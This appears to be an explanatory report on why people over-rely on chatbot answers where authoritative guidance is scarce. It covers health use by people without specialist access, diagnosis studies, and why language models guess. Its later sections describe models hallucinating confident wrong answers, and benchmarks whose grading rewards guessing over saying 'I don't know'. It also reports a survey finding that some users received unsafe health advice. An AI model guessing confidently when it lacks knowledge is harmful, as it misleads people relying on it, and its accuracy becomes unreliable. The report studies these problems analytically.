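| Subtle invention | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaring invention | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of the inventions without making them doubt accurate answers. The improvement was modest, and people still rated the subtle inventions above the middle of the scale. It also depended on good search results, about 91% of which contained at least one correct answer, partly because the researchers had left out obscure questions. Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in new false stories, for which good results were much scarcer.

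People who ran their own search were also more confident in their ratings than people without search results, whether the answer was accurate or a subtle invention. Where search results are poor, searching might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Who checks

Nahar and colleagues put the search results in front of people or required them to search. Outside an experiment, people decide for themselves whether to search, and some evidence suggests that this decision is mostly a habit. *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which sites people opened.

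Most participants consulted ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). In the statistical model, the likelihood of checking varied enormously between people but not at all between questions. Neither the accuracy nor the tone of the chatbot's answer made a detectable difference. The best predictor was trust in chatbots, and people who trusted them more opened fewer websites.

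If checking is a habit, people will not necessarily check less in an information void than elsewhere. People who never check will accept whatever the chatbot writes on any subject, while those who always check may find only the page behind the chatbot's wrong answer when they look into a void. Even in this experiment, people who visited more websites did not get more answers right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites conflict, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil.

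When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were somewhat more likely to open other websites and much less likely to agree with the chatbot's answer. Their opinion of the difficulty predicted agreement better than whether the answer was right. This complicates the argument from the crowd photographs, where people took more advice when a task was hard for them. Questions in an information void are hard for both the person and the chatbot, so one effect would increase reliance on the chatbot and the other would reduce it. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people realise that the chatbot has little information to draw on.

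People who felt more familiar with the topic also agreed with wrong answers more often, the opposite of what the national security professionals did. The order of the questions may explain this. Participants rated their familiarity, and how hard the question was for the chatbot, only after they had read its answer and made their choice. A fluent answer can make a subject feel familiar, and someone who has just rejected an answer may conclude that the question was too hard for the chatbot. The researchers also measured trust at the end, so the trust ratings may partly reflect how the session went. Many people quit when asked to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

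Surveys also find large differences between people. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a representative survey of the British public by the polling firm Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. It found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode monthly finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40% of daily users.

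Around a third of users felt no need to click to check a source when they completely distrusted it, the same share as when they completely trusted it. Some people presumably give up on an answer they distrust instead of investigating it.

These are statements about what people would do, collected for publishers who lose money when readers do not click. People probably click less than they say they would, as the 1% figure cited earlier suggests. MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* describes a randomised trial in which 1,000 people used Google with or without AI Overviews. The summaries reduced clicks to websites without making people more satisfied.

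People say they take more care when the stakes are high. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), only a third of respondents said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, but many said they checked answers about health and politics against traditional sources. Checking is sensible where such sources exist. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier experiments found that sources can help people reject wrong answers, while explanations can make them rely on an answer more. In an information void, a model can still write a good explanation, but it has few good sources to cite.

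### A hard question is not the same as a void

Difficulty and the absence of guidance often go together, but not always. Tax law is hard but has an enormous official literature. "Is this supplement safe for a child?" sounds easy, but a parent may not know that nobody has studied it. The effect that Bogert and colleagues found depends on people seeing that a task is hard, so it would not apply when people do not notice that they are in a void. The crowd photographs also had definite answers that a computer could plausibly work out by counting, which is not true of questions that lack evidence.

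A direct test would vary how much authoritative material is available, hold constant the difficulty of the question and the quality of the AI's answers, and measure how often people accept those answers. Searches of the preprint literature found no such experiment, though medical journals may contain one. The claim that people rely on chatbots more because expert guidance is missing is therefore still inferred from studies of other questions.

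The closest evidence comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films that hardly anyone writes about, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. This is a coverage gap, since anyone can watch the films but a language model learns mostly from text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

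In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The drop was larger in a replication, from 44% to 3%. In the later experiments, among people with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

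Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In the third study, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. People with AI still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. At those rates, the average person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The payments led people to consult the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. People also declined less when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does. With no money at stake, they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

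This is strong evidence that people over-rely on AI in a coverage gap, and that they do so by answering when they could have abstained. But the experiments included no well-covered questions for comparison. Where no money was at stake, people consulted the AI on about nine questions in ten, so the rate could hardly be much higher elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues report that the effect appeared for famous films as well as obscure ones, and suggest that it does not depend on how familiar people are with the material. If so, people may over-rely on AI at similar rates everywhere, and information voids may do more harm only because the AI's answers there are worse.

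Following the AI was also more reasonable than these results suggest. Nobody told participants that it was nearly always wrong, and people used to better models had reason to trust it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly. The only question all three got wrong was the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

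The missing experiment, a test of whether a lack of guidance increases over-reliance, would not be hard to run. Researchers could invent a supplement and give everyone the same chatbot answer about it, right for some people and wrong for others. Half of the participants could also search a small set of web pages that included a regulator's warning, while the other half would find only the seller's pages. If missing guidance increases over-reliance, the second half should accept more of the wrong answers. Another group, given the seller's pages but no chatbot, would show whether people would have been misled without it. Surveys of people who ask a chatbot because they cannot see a doctor are closer to real life, but they cannot separate the effect of lacking a doctor from the effects of other differences between those people and everyone else.

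## People who ask a chatbot because they cannot reach a specialist

Health care is often hard to access. A patient may wait four months for a rheumatologist to explain a blood test, but can ask ChatGPT the same night. If people rely on AI most where human guidance is scarce, that should show in who asks chatbots about health, how much they trust the answers, and what they do next.

### What research on information seeking predicts

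Scholars had conflicting ideas about this long before chatbots. The idea closest to the hypothesis comes from the sociologist Sandra Ball-Rokeach and the communication researcher Melvin DeFleur, who argued in 1976 that people depend more on a medium when they have fewer alternatives, and that the more they depend on it, the more its messages change what they believe and do. If so, people without a doctor should use chatbots more than people with one, and the same answer should influence them more.

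According to the principle of least effort, which the linguist George Zipf set out in 1949, people tend to take the easiest source that seems good enough, even when they could reach a better one. Asking a chatbot is easier than phoning a clinic for nearly everyone, so people with excellent doctors are likely to use chatbots heavily too.

Nicholas Belkin, an information scientist, pointed out in 1980 that people often know something is missing from their knowledge but cannot say what. Older search systems required them to name what was missing. A chatbot accepts a rambling description, so Belkin's idea predicts that people will bring it symptoms and test results they do not understand. It also predicts that people who don't know which facts matter will leave some of them out.

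Elfreda Chatman, who studied janitors, retired women and prisoners, found that people in what she called information poverty often hid their problems because asking for help would expose them. They also distrusted advice from outsiders. A chatbot's privacy should attract such people, but its advice also comes from outside their group. Chatman's work is therefore more useful for predicting which subjects people raise with chatbots than how many people use them.

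### Who asks chatbots about health

About a third of American adults use AI for health information. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March for *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice* and found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). In a second poll, *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice*, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% ever use AI for health, based on a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults.

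Whether people with less access to care use chatbots more depends on how one measures access. People without insurance use them more than people with insurance, but people with lower incomes use them less than people with higher incomes. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* gives the insurance breakdown from KFF's first poll. Healthcare Dive reports a similar insurance gap from an earlier Pew survey, and the gap remained after Pew accounted for age, income and other factors.

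| Survey | What it measured | Less access | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, early 2026 | Asked AI about physical or mental health in the past year | Uninsured: 40% | Insured: 31% |
| KFF, early 2026 | Asked AI about mental health in the past year | Uninsured: 30% | Insured: 14% |
| Pew, report of April 2026 | Use AI for health often or extremely often | Uninsured: 11% | Insured: 7% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for health | Lower income: 28% | Upper income: 48% |

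The gap in chatbot use between insured and uninsured people is fairly small. Pew Research Center calls uninsured people "modestly more likely" to get health information from chatbots or social media. In KFF's poll, insurance made no difference to whether people asked about physical health, so the gap in that poll comes from questions about mental health. If one adult in ten lacks insurance, Pew's figures imply that uninsured people make up only about 15% of frequent users. The rest have insurance and could, at least in principle, see a doctor.

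Insurance is also a crude measure of access to specialists. Having it does not shorten the wait for a rheumatologist, and none of these comparisons identifies people who are waiting for one.

Convenience explains most of this chatbot use better than lack of access does. In KFF's first poll, 65% of users said wanting quick advice was a major reason, compared with 19% who could not afford a provider and 18% who had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Income affects why people use chatbots more than whether they use them. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% of adults had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

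About three in ten lower-income adults use AI for health each month, and in KFF's first poll about a third of lower-income users named cost as a major reason. As a rough estimate, then, one in ten lower-income adults fits the hypothesis.

Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur may also have been right that people turn to a substitute, without saying which one. In KFF's second poll, 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly, a larger share than used AI. For some of them, the realistic alternative to asking a chatbot is watching a video posted by a stranger.

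There is some support for Chatman as well. More than a third of users in KFF's first poll said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 21% of recent users in Gallup's survey had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to ask AI about mental health (21% and 19%, against 12%), but not about physical health. Stigma could explain this, but so could the price of therapy. Two other findings are relevant to Belkin. A quarter of Americans now use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Kikuchi and colleagues, and 28% of KFF's users had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

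### Questions at night and far from a hospital

OpenAI can count ChatGPT messages rather than rely on people's memories of what they did. Two figures in its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) seem to show people using ChatGPT because care is out of reach. Seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside 8am to 5pm, and people in "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, send over 580,000 health messages a week.

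Neither figure comes with a baseline. The hours outside 8am to 5pm make up 63% of the week, or 73% if clinics also close at weekends. People sleep through many of those hours, so seven in ten does suggest busy evenings, but people with daytime jobs probably ask ChatGPT about other subjects in the evening too. OpenAI does not give the share for other subjects, which would show whether health questions differ. More usefully, PBS reported that about four in ten people in Gallup's survey wanted help outside business hours.

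The hospital-desert figure should be compared with messages per person elsewhere. Wyoming ranks first among states in OpenAI's data, with 4.15% of its health messages coming from hospital deserts, but whether that is high depends on what share of Wyoming's population lives in one. Some of those residents may have a family doctor nearby. OpenAI's figures are also hard to reconcile, because its state counts for a sample month add up to about 555,000 messages, fewer than it reports for a single week.

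OpenAI has an obvious interest in this. The same document urges the US Food and Drug Administration to clarify the rules for consumer AI medical devices, and OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* repeats both figures. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five adults had used AI for health in the past three months, nearly double the share KFF found for a whole year.

### Using, trusting and acting

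Many people who use chatbots for health information say they distrust them. In KFF's first poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Gallup found much less trust among users. Raynes and Maese report that a third of recent users trusted the information (only 4% strongly), a third distrusted it, and the remaining third chose a neutral option. Gallup's inclusion of that option probably explains part of the difference.

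In Gallup's survey, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. If only a quarter of the country's roughly 270 million adults have ever used AI for health, 14% of them is about 9 million.

Skipping a visit is not always a mistake, since many visits turn out to be unnecessary. But about one in ten recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, and that figure leaves out any bad advice they didn't notice.

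The best sign that AI is replacing care comes from mental health. Only 42% of people who asked AI about mental health later followed up with a professional, compared with 58% of those who asked about physical health. Uninsured people also use AI for mental health at twice the rate of insured people. But some of these users would never have seen a therapist, so AI did not replace care for them.

The published results do not compare trust or follow-up between people with and without a doctor, so the second half of Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur's theory, that dependence makes people easier to influence, remains mostly untested. Some poll results hint at this effect. Healthcare Dive reports that 45% of frequent users rated AI health information as highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users, and uninsured people are more likely to be frequent users. But the gap in ratings may exist because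 people who find chatbots accurate use them more. In another poll, KFF found that people without a trusted provider were more likely to believe myths about vaccines, and so were people who used AI or social media for health at least weekly. We cannot tell from that poll whether chatbots spread the myths, and most chatbots would presumably have corrected them.

### Rare diseases

Access gaps are widest for rare diseases. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. There are thousands of such diseases, so a family doctor may never see a particular one. In a European survey of more than 6,500 patients, published in 2024, the average time to diagnosis was 4.7 years. For much of that time, a specialist somewhere could probably have recognised the disease, but the patient didn't know which specialist to look for, an extreme form of Belkin's problem.

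A language model has learned from text about far more diseases than any one doctor treats, so it may well suggest the right one. How much weight the suggestion deserves depends on who is asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot suggests a certain rare disease to 90% of people who have it and 2% of people who have similar symptoms for another reason. Suppose also that there are two groups of 20,000 people with these symptoms, one whose symptoms have just begun and one whose doctors have already ruled out the common causes.

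| | New symptoms | Common causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correct suggestions | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms | 400 | 380 |
| Share of suggestions that are correct | 2% | 70% |

The chatbot performs equally well in both columns. For someone with new symptoms, its suggestion is at most a reason to ask about a cheap test, but the same suggestion gives someone who has spent three years seeing doctors good grounds to press for a referral. Long waits can make reliance more reasonable, partly because the patient is desperate but also because doctors have already ruled out the ordinary explanations.

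After a rare disease is diagnosed, the main problem often shifts from access to specialists to a lack of evidence, because few researchers have run trials on so few patients. In one of two such stories in OpenAI's report, Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to find studies and case reports supporting a treatment that a clinician had recommended and an insurer had refused to cover. The resulting literature review helped him win in arbitration. This is a sensible way to rely on a chatbot, since a clinician had already chosen the treatment and anyone could look up the citations.

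The other story concerns a rare food allergy. A patient of the immunologist Oral Alpan stopped reacting to wheat while taking dupilumab, an eczema drug, and the symptoms came back when an insurance problem interrupted the treatment. Alpan's team found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on the drug. Before publishing, Alpan and a colleague described a case to GPT-5 Pro, and the model ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. This was impressive given how little had been published on the question, but Alpan already knew which answer to look for. A patient reading the same list at home could not have told a good suggestion from a poor one.

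OpenAI chose both stories, and KFF, Gallup and Pew do not report separate results for people with rare diseases, so it is hard to say how typical the stories are.

### Good diagnosis by AI, poor diagnosis by its users

The strongest evidence for asking an AI comes from tests of diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinical experts. The simulated panel chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis after each result.

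*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or an AI chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in the 2026 study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

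The reference materials matter because critics of the 2025 version had a fair complaint. Doctors in that test scored 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Sizov (2026) notes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the new study still leaves out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. But generalists are the right comparison for someone who cannot see a specialist.

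The evidence for this result goes beyond simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

In these studies, however, the AI worked from cases that professionals had written up. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the details. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), they gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating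 them at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

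Much of the loss happened in the conversation. People often gave the chatbot only part of the scenario, as Belkin's idea would suggest, and when it offered several possible conditions, they did not reliably pick the right one. The model's knowledge was adequate, at least for naming conditions, but people still came away with poor answers. When people cannot reach a specialist, this kind of failure is more likely than hallucination.

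Results may be better now. The three models date from 2024, and participants were paid to act out someone else's illness, so they may have been less thorough than a person in pain. MAI-DxO also deals with part of the problem by choosing the questions itself, and Sizov reports that much of the improvement in Microsoft's tests came from stronger underlying models, which the public can use too. But the simulated patients in those tests answer from a case file, whereas a real patient may forget, misunderstand or be too embarrassed to mention something. A person at home also can't order a biopsy. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The most useful experiment for understanding access gaps would repeat the Oxford design with a 2026 model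 and people who are waiting for an appointment.

### When scarce guidance makes reliance reasonable

A chatbot's answer is no better when the person asking cannot see a doctor, but that person has different alternatives. Most people in the surveys would otherwise use a search engine, and the Oxford control group did at least as well with search engines as the other participants did with chatbots. The case for using a chatbot is stronger for people who would otherwise ask on social media or do nothing.

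The risk of relying on a chatbot also depends on whether it advises seeking care or waiting. OpenAI's report describes Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother took a reading that confirmed the high blood pressure and went to hospital. If the warning had been wrong, the family would have lost only the minute it took to check. If ChatGPT had wrongly attributed the vision loss to fatigue, her mother might have stayed at home and come to much greater harm.

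It is reasonable to follow a chatbot's advice to seek care or ask for a particular test on fairly weak evidence, but advice to stay at home or stop a medicine needs much stronger evidence. The 14% of recent users who skipped a visit were following advice of this second kind. A pharmacist or a nurse's phone line can often check such advice, even where the wait for a specialist is months long. The risk is lower when people use a chatbot to explain a lab result or prepare questions for an appointment, and the model's training data usually contains plenty of good guidance on these tasks.

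The hardest cases are those in which a patient who cannot get an appointment naturally but wrongly assumes that a specialist would have had the answer. Specialists often do, but for many rare diseases, and for treatments that nobody has tested in human trials, they would have said that nobody knows. A chatbot that gives such a patient a confident answer seems to make up for the missing appointment, but it hides the lack of evidence. The patient would find this hard to notice, much as people estimating the size of large crowds followed bad advice about as readily as good advice.

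## Obscure facts and why models guess

A chatbot that does not search the web faces an information void when the answer to a question was missing from its training text or too rare in it to learn, even if anyone could look it up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Three different dates are a good sign of guessing, but someone who asked only once would have seen just one of them.

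### How rare facts get lost in training

In training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and after each batch of text the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages in different wordings, so the adjustments add up. A birthday that appears in only one obituary gets one small adjustment, which later training on other subjects can undo. The model still learns from thousands of obituaries that a date follows the word "born", so it can produce a plausible date for anyone.

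Models also guess at names. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give an example in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked what "PGGB" stands for, one of its suggestions was "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which sounds like a real organisation but does not exist.

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of rarity by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that this relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few training documents covered. Letting a model retrieve documents reduced the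 problem.

Mallen and colleagues also found that models were worse at memorising facts about obscure subjects, according to *CoLoTa* (2025), a later paper on reasoning about such subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted subjects into three groups by popularity and found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 fell with each step down in popularity. Even for popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly, and it answered only 16% of questions correctly about the best-known subjects in academia.

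Newer models recall far more facts. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without web search run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% by September. In October the firm replaced questions that had become too easy with new ones, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now gets 79% right, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

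This progress makes the estimate by Kandpal and colleagues look too pessimistic, but does not test it directly. Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by domain, not by how often each fact appears on the web, so the gains could have come mostly from moderately rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their February survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and local knowledge. The strongest current models came out after that survey. Most likely, the void in training data has shrunk a good deal since 2022, and the facts still in it are more obscure.

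### A minimum error rate for base models

Kalai and colleagues prove that some guessing follows from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The first stage produces a base model, which developers then train further to behave as an assistant.

Suppose a base model is trained on 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone who appears nowhere else in the set. If we remove any one statement, the other 999 will still mention the same person unless it was one of those 200. The chance that another statement from the same source is about someone new is therefore about 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

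Suppose people ask the model for birthdays, asking about each person as often as that person comes up in the source. About 20% of the questions will be about people who weren't in its training data. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if the model answers these questions as readily as the others, it will get nearly all of these wrong.

The number of facts seen once serves only to estimate how many facts the model never saw, so the argument still works if the model memorises every fact it saw once. If it forgets some of those facts, its error rate will be higher.

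Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts seen once the singleton rate. With N training examples,

sr = (questions answered exactly once in the training data) ÷ N

Their theorem then says that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ is a measure of poor calibration. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum falls to about 8%. The bound is therefore close to the singleton rate only when the data set is very large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a well-calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so for large data sets a model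 can come close to the bound.

The term δ allows for models that avoid errors by declining to answer. It is the difference between how often responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/m appear in the model's own output and how often they appear in the training text. The two frequencies should nearly match after the first stage of training, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down would have improved the model's predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the training text very badly, so its δ is large and the theorem does not rule it out.

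The underlying idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Roughly, a base model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting an even mix of true and false ones. In the birthday example, the model can do no better than chance for the 20% of people missing from its training data, so it misclassifies about 10% of all statements. Doubling that gives a generation error rate of at least about 20%, which matches the singleton rate.

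The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, that each question has one right answer unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask questions as often as they appear in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect that the mistakes and varied wordings in real data would usually raise the error rate. But patterns among answers could lower it. The side effects of an obscure drug often resemble those of better-known drugs of the same type, so a model can guess them much more accurately than a stranger's birthday.

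An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had a similar bound but did not include user questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The minimum does not apply to a finished chatbot that has this option. Further training can teach a model to decline, although it will then imitate the training text less closely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, even though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

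### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers have good reason to train models to decline to answer when they don't know, yet many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than declining.

A model that has learned the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test would score 60 if it declined to answer the other 40. If its best guesses on those 40 were right a quarter of the time, guessing would raise its score to 70 but also produce 30 wrong answers. A developer who chose the higher-scoring version would therefore choose the one that guesses.

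Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

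p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper gives 2, which does not follow from its formula). A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 70% sure should decline, since its average score for answering would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. On the imaginary test, the version that guesses would get 70 right and 30 wrong and score 70 − 90 = −20, while the version that declines would still score 60.

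Stating the threshold matters because no single threshold suits every use. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may accept a guess that is 50% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. A parent asking about a dose might want at least 90%, which corresponds to a penalty of 9. If the instructions state the threshold, the same model can answer freely in the first case and cautiously in the second, and testers can check whether it adjusts.

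The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing it explains, because that depends on how closely developers train their models to these tests. Developers also train on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer a confident reply to "I don't know". Still, something in later training seems to distort confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated but the model was less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of their argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

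### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures what models do when they have not learned an answer. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, with answers taken from authoritative sources. The test therefore covers facts that are hard to recall, but not questions that lack evidence, so a model that rarely guesses on it might still give a confident answer about a supplement that no one has studied.

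The "hallucination rate" in this test is the share of questions that the model could not answer correctly on which it guessed:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

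GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly, so it is not the percentage of its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which can be used to estimate what four models did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
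|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which places its accuracy between about 65% and 79%. At its rate of 59%, it would have gotten between 12 and 21 of every 100 questions wrong.

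A model's rate can get worse as the model learns more. Fable 5.2 answers 12 questions in 100 incorrectly. If it still got 12 wrong but only 48 right, the same number right as Argon, its rate would be 23% instead of 57%. The rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may be partly due to this effect.

The rate is useful for information voids, though, because it covers only questions that the model could not answer correctly. Someone whose questions are mostly that obscure gets little benefit from Fable 5.2's high accuracy elsewhere. Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, compared with about one in 25 for Argon. For someone who asks a mixture of questions, the last column is more relevant, and the models are much closer together there.

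### What the differences say about training

Carbon and Opus 5.5 score within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' overall capability index, but Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% and Opus 5.5's is 50%. General ability therefore does not determine how much a model guesses. The gap most likely comes from how each company trained its model to behave when unsure, although the scores cannot show which step of training caused it.

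A company can also change this quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older set of questions, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Since GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 38 to about 19 per 100 questions.

The amount of reasoning matters as well as training. Carbon's rate is 11% at its high reasoning setting, where it spends more computation on each answer, but 4% at medium. Extra reasoning may lead the model to give an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

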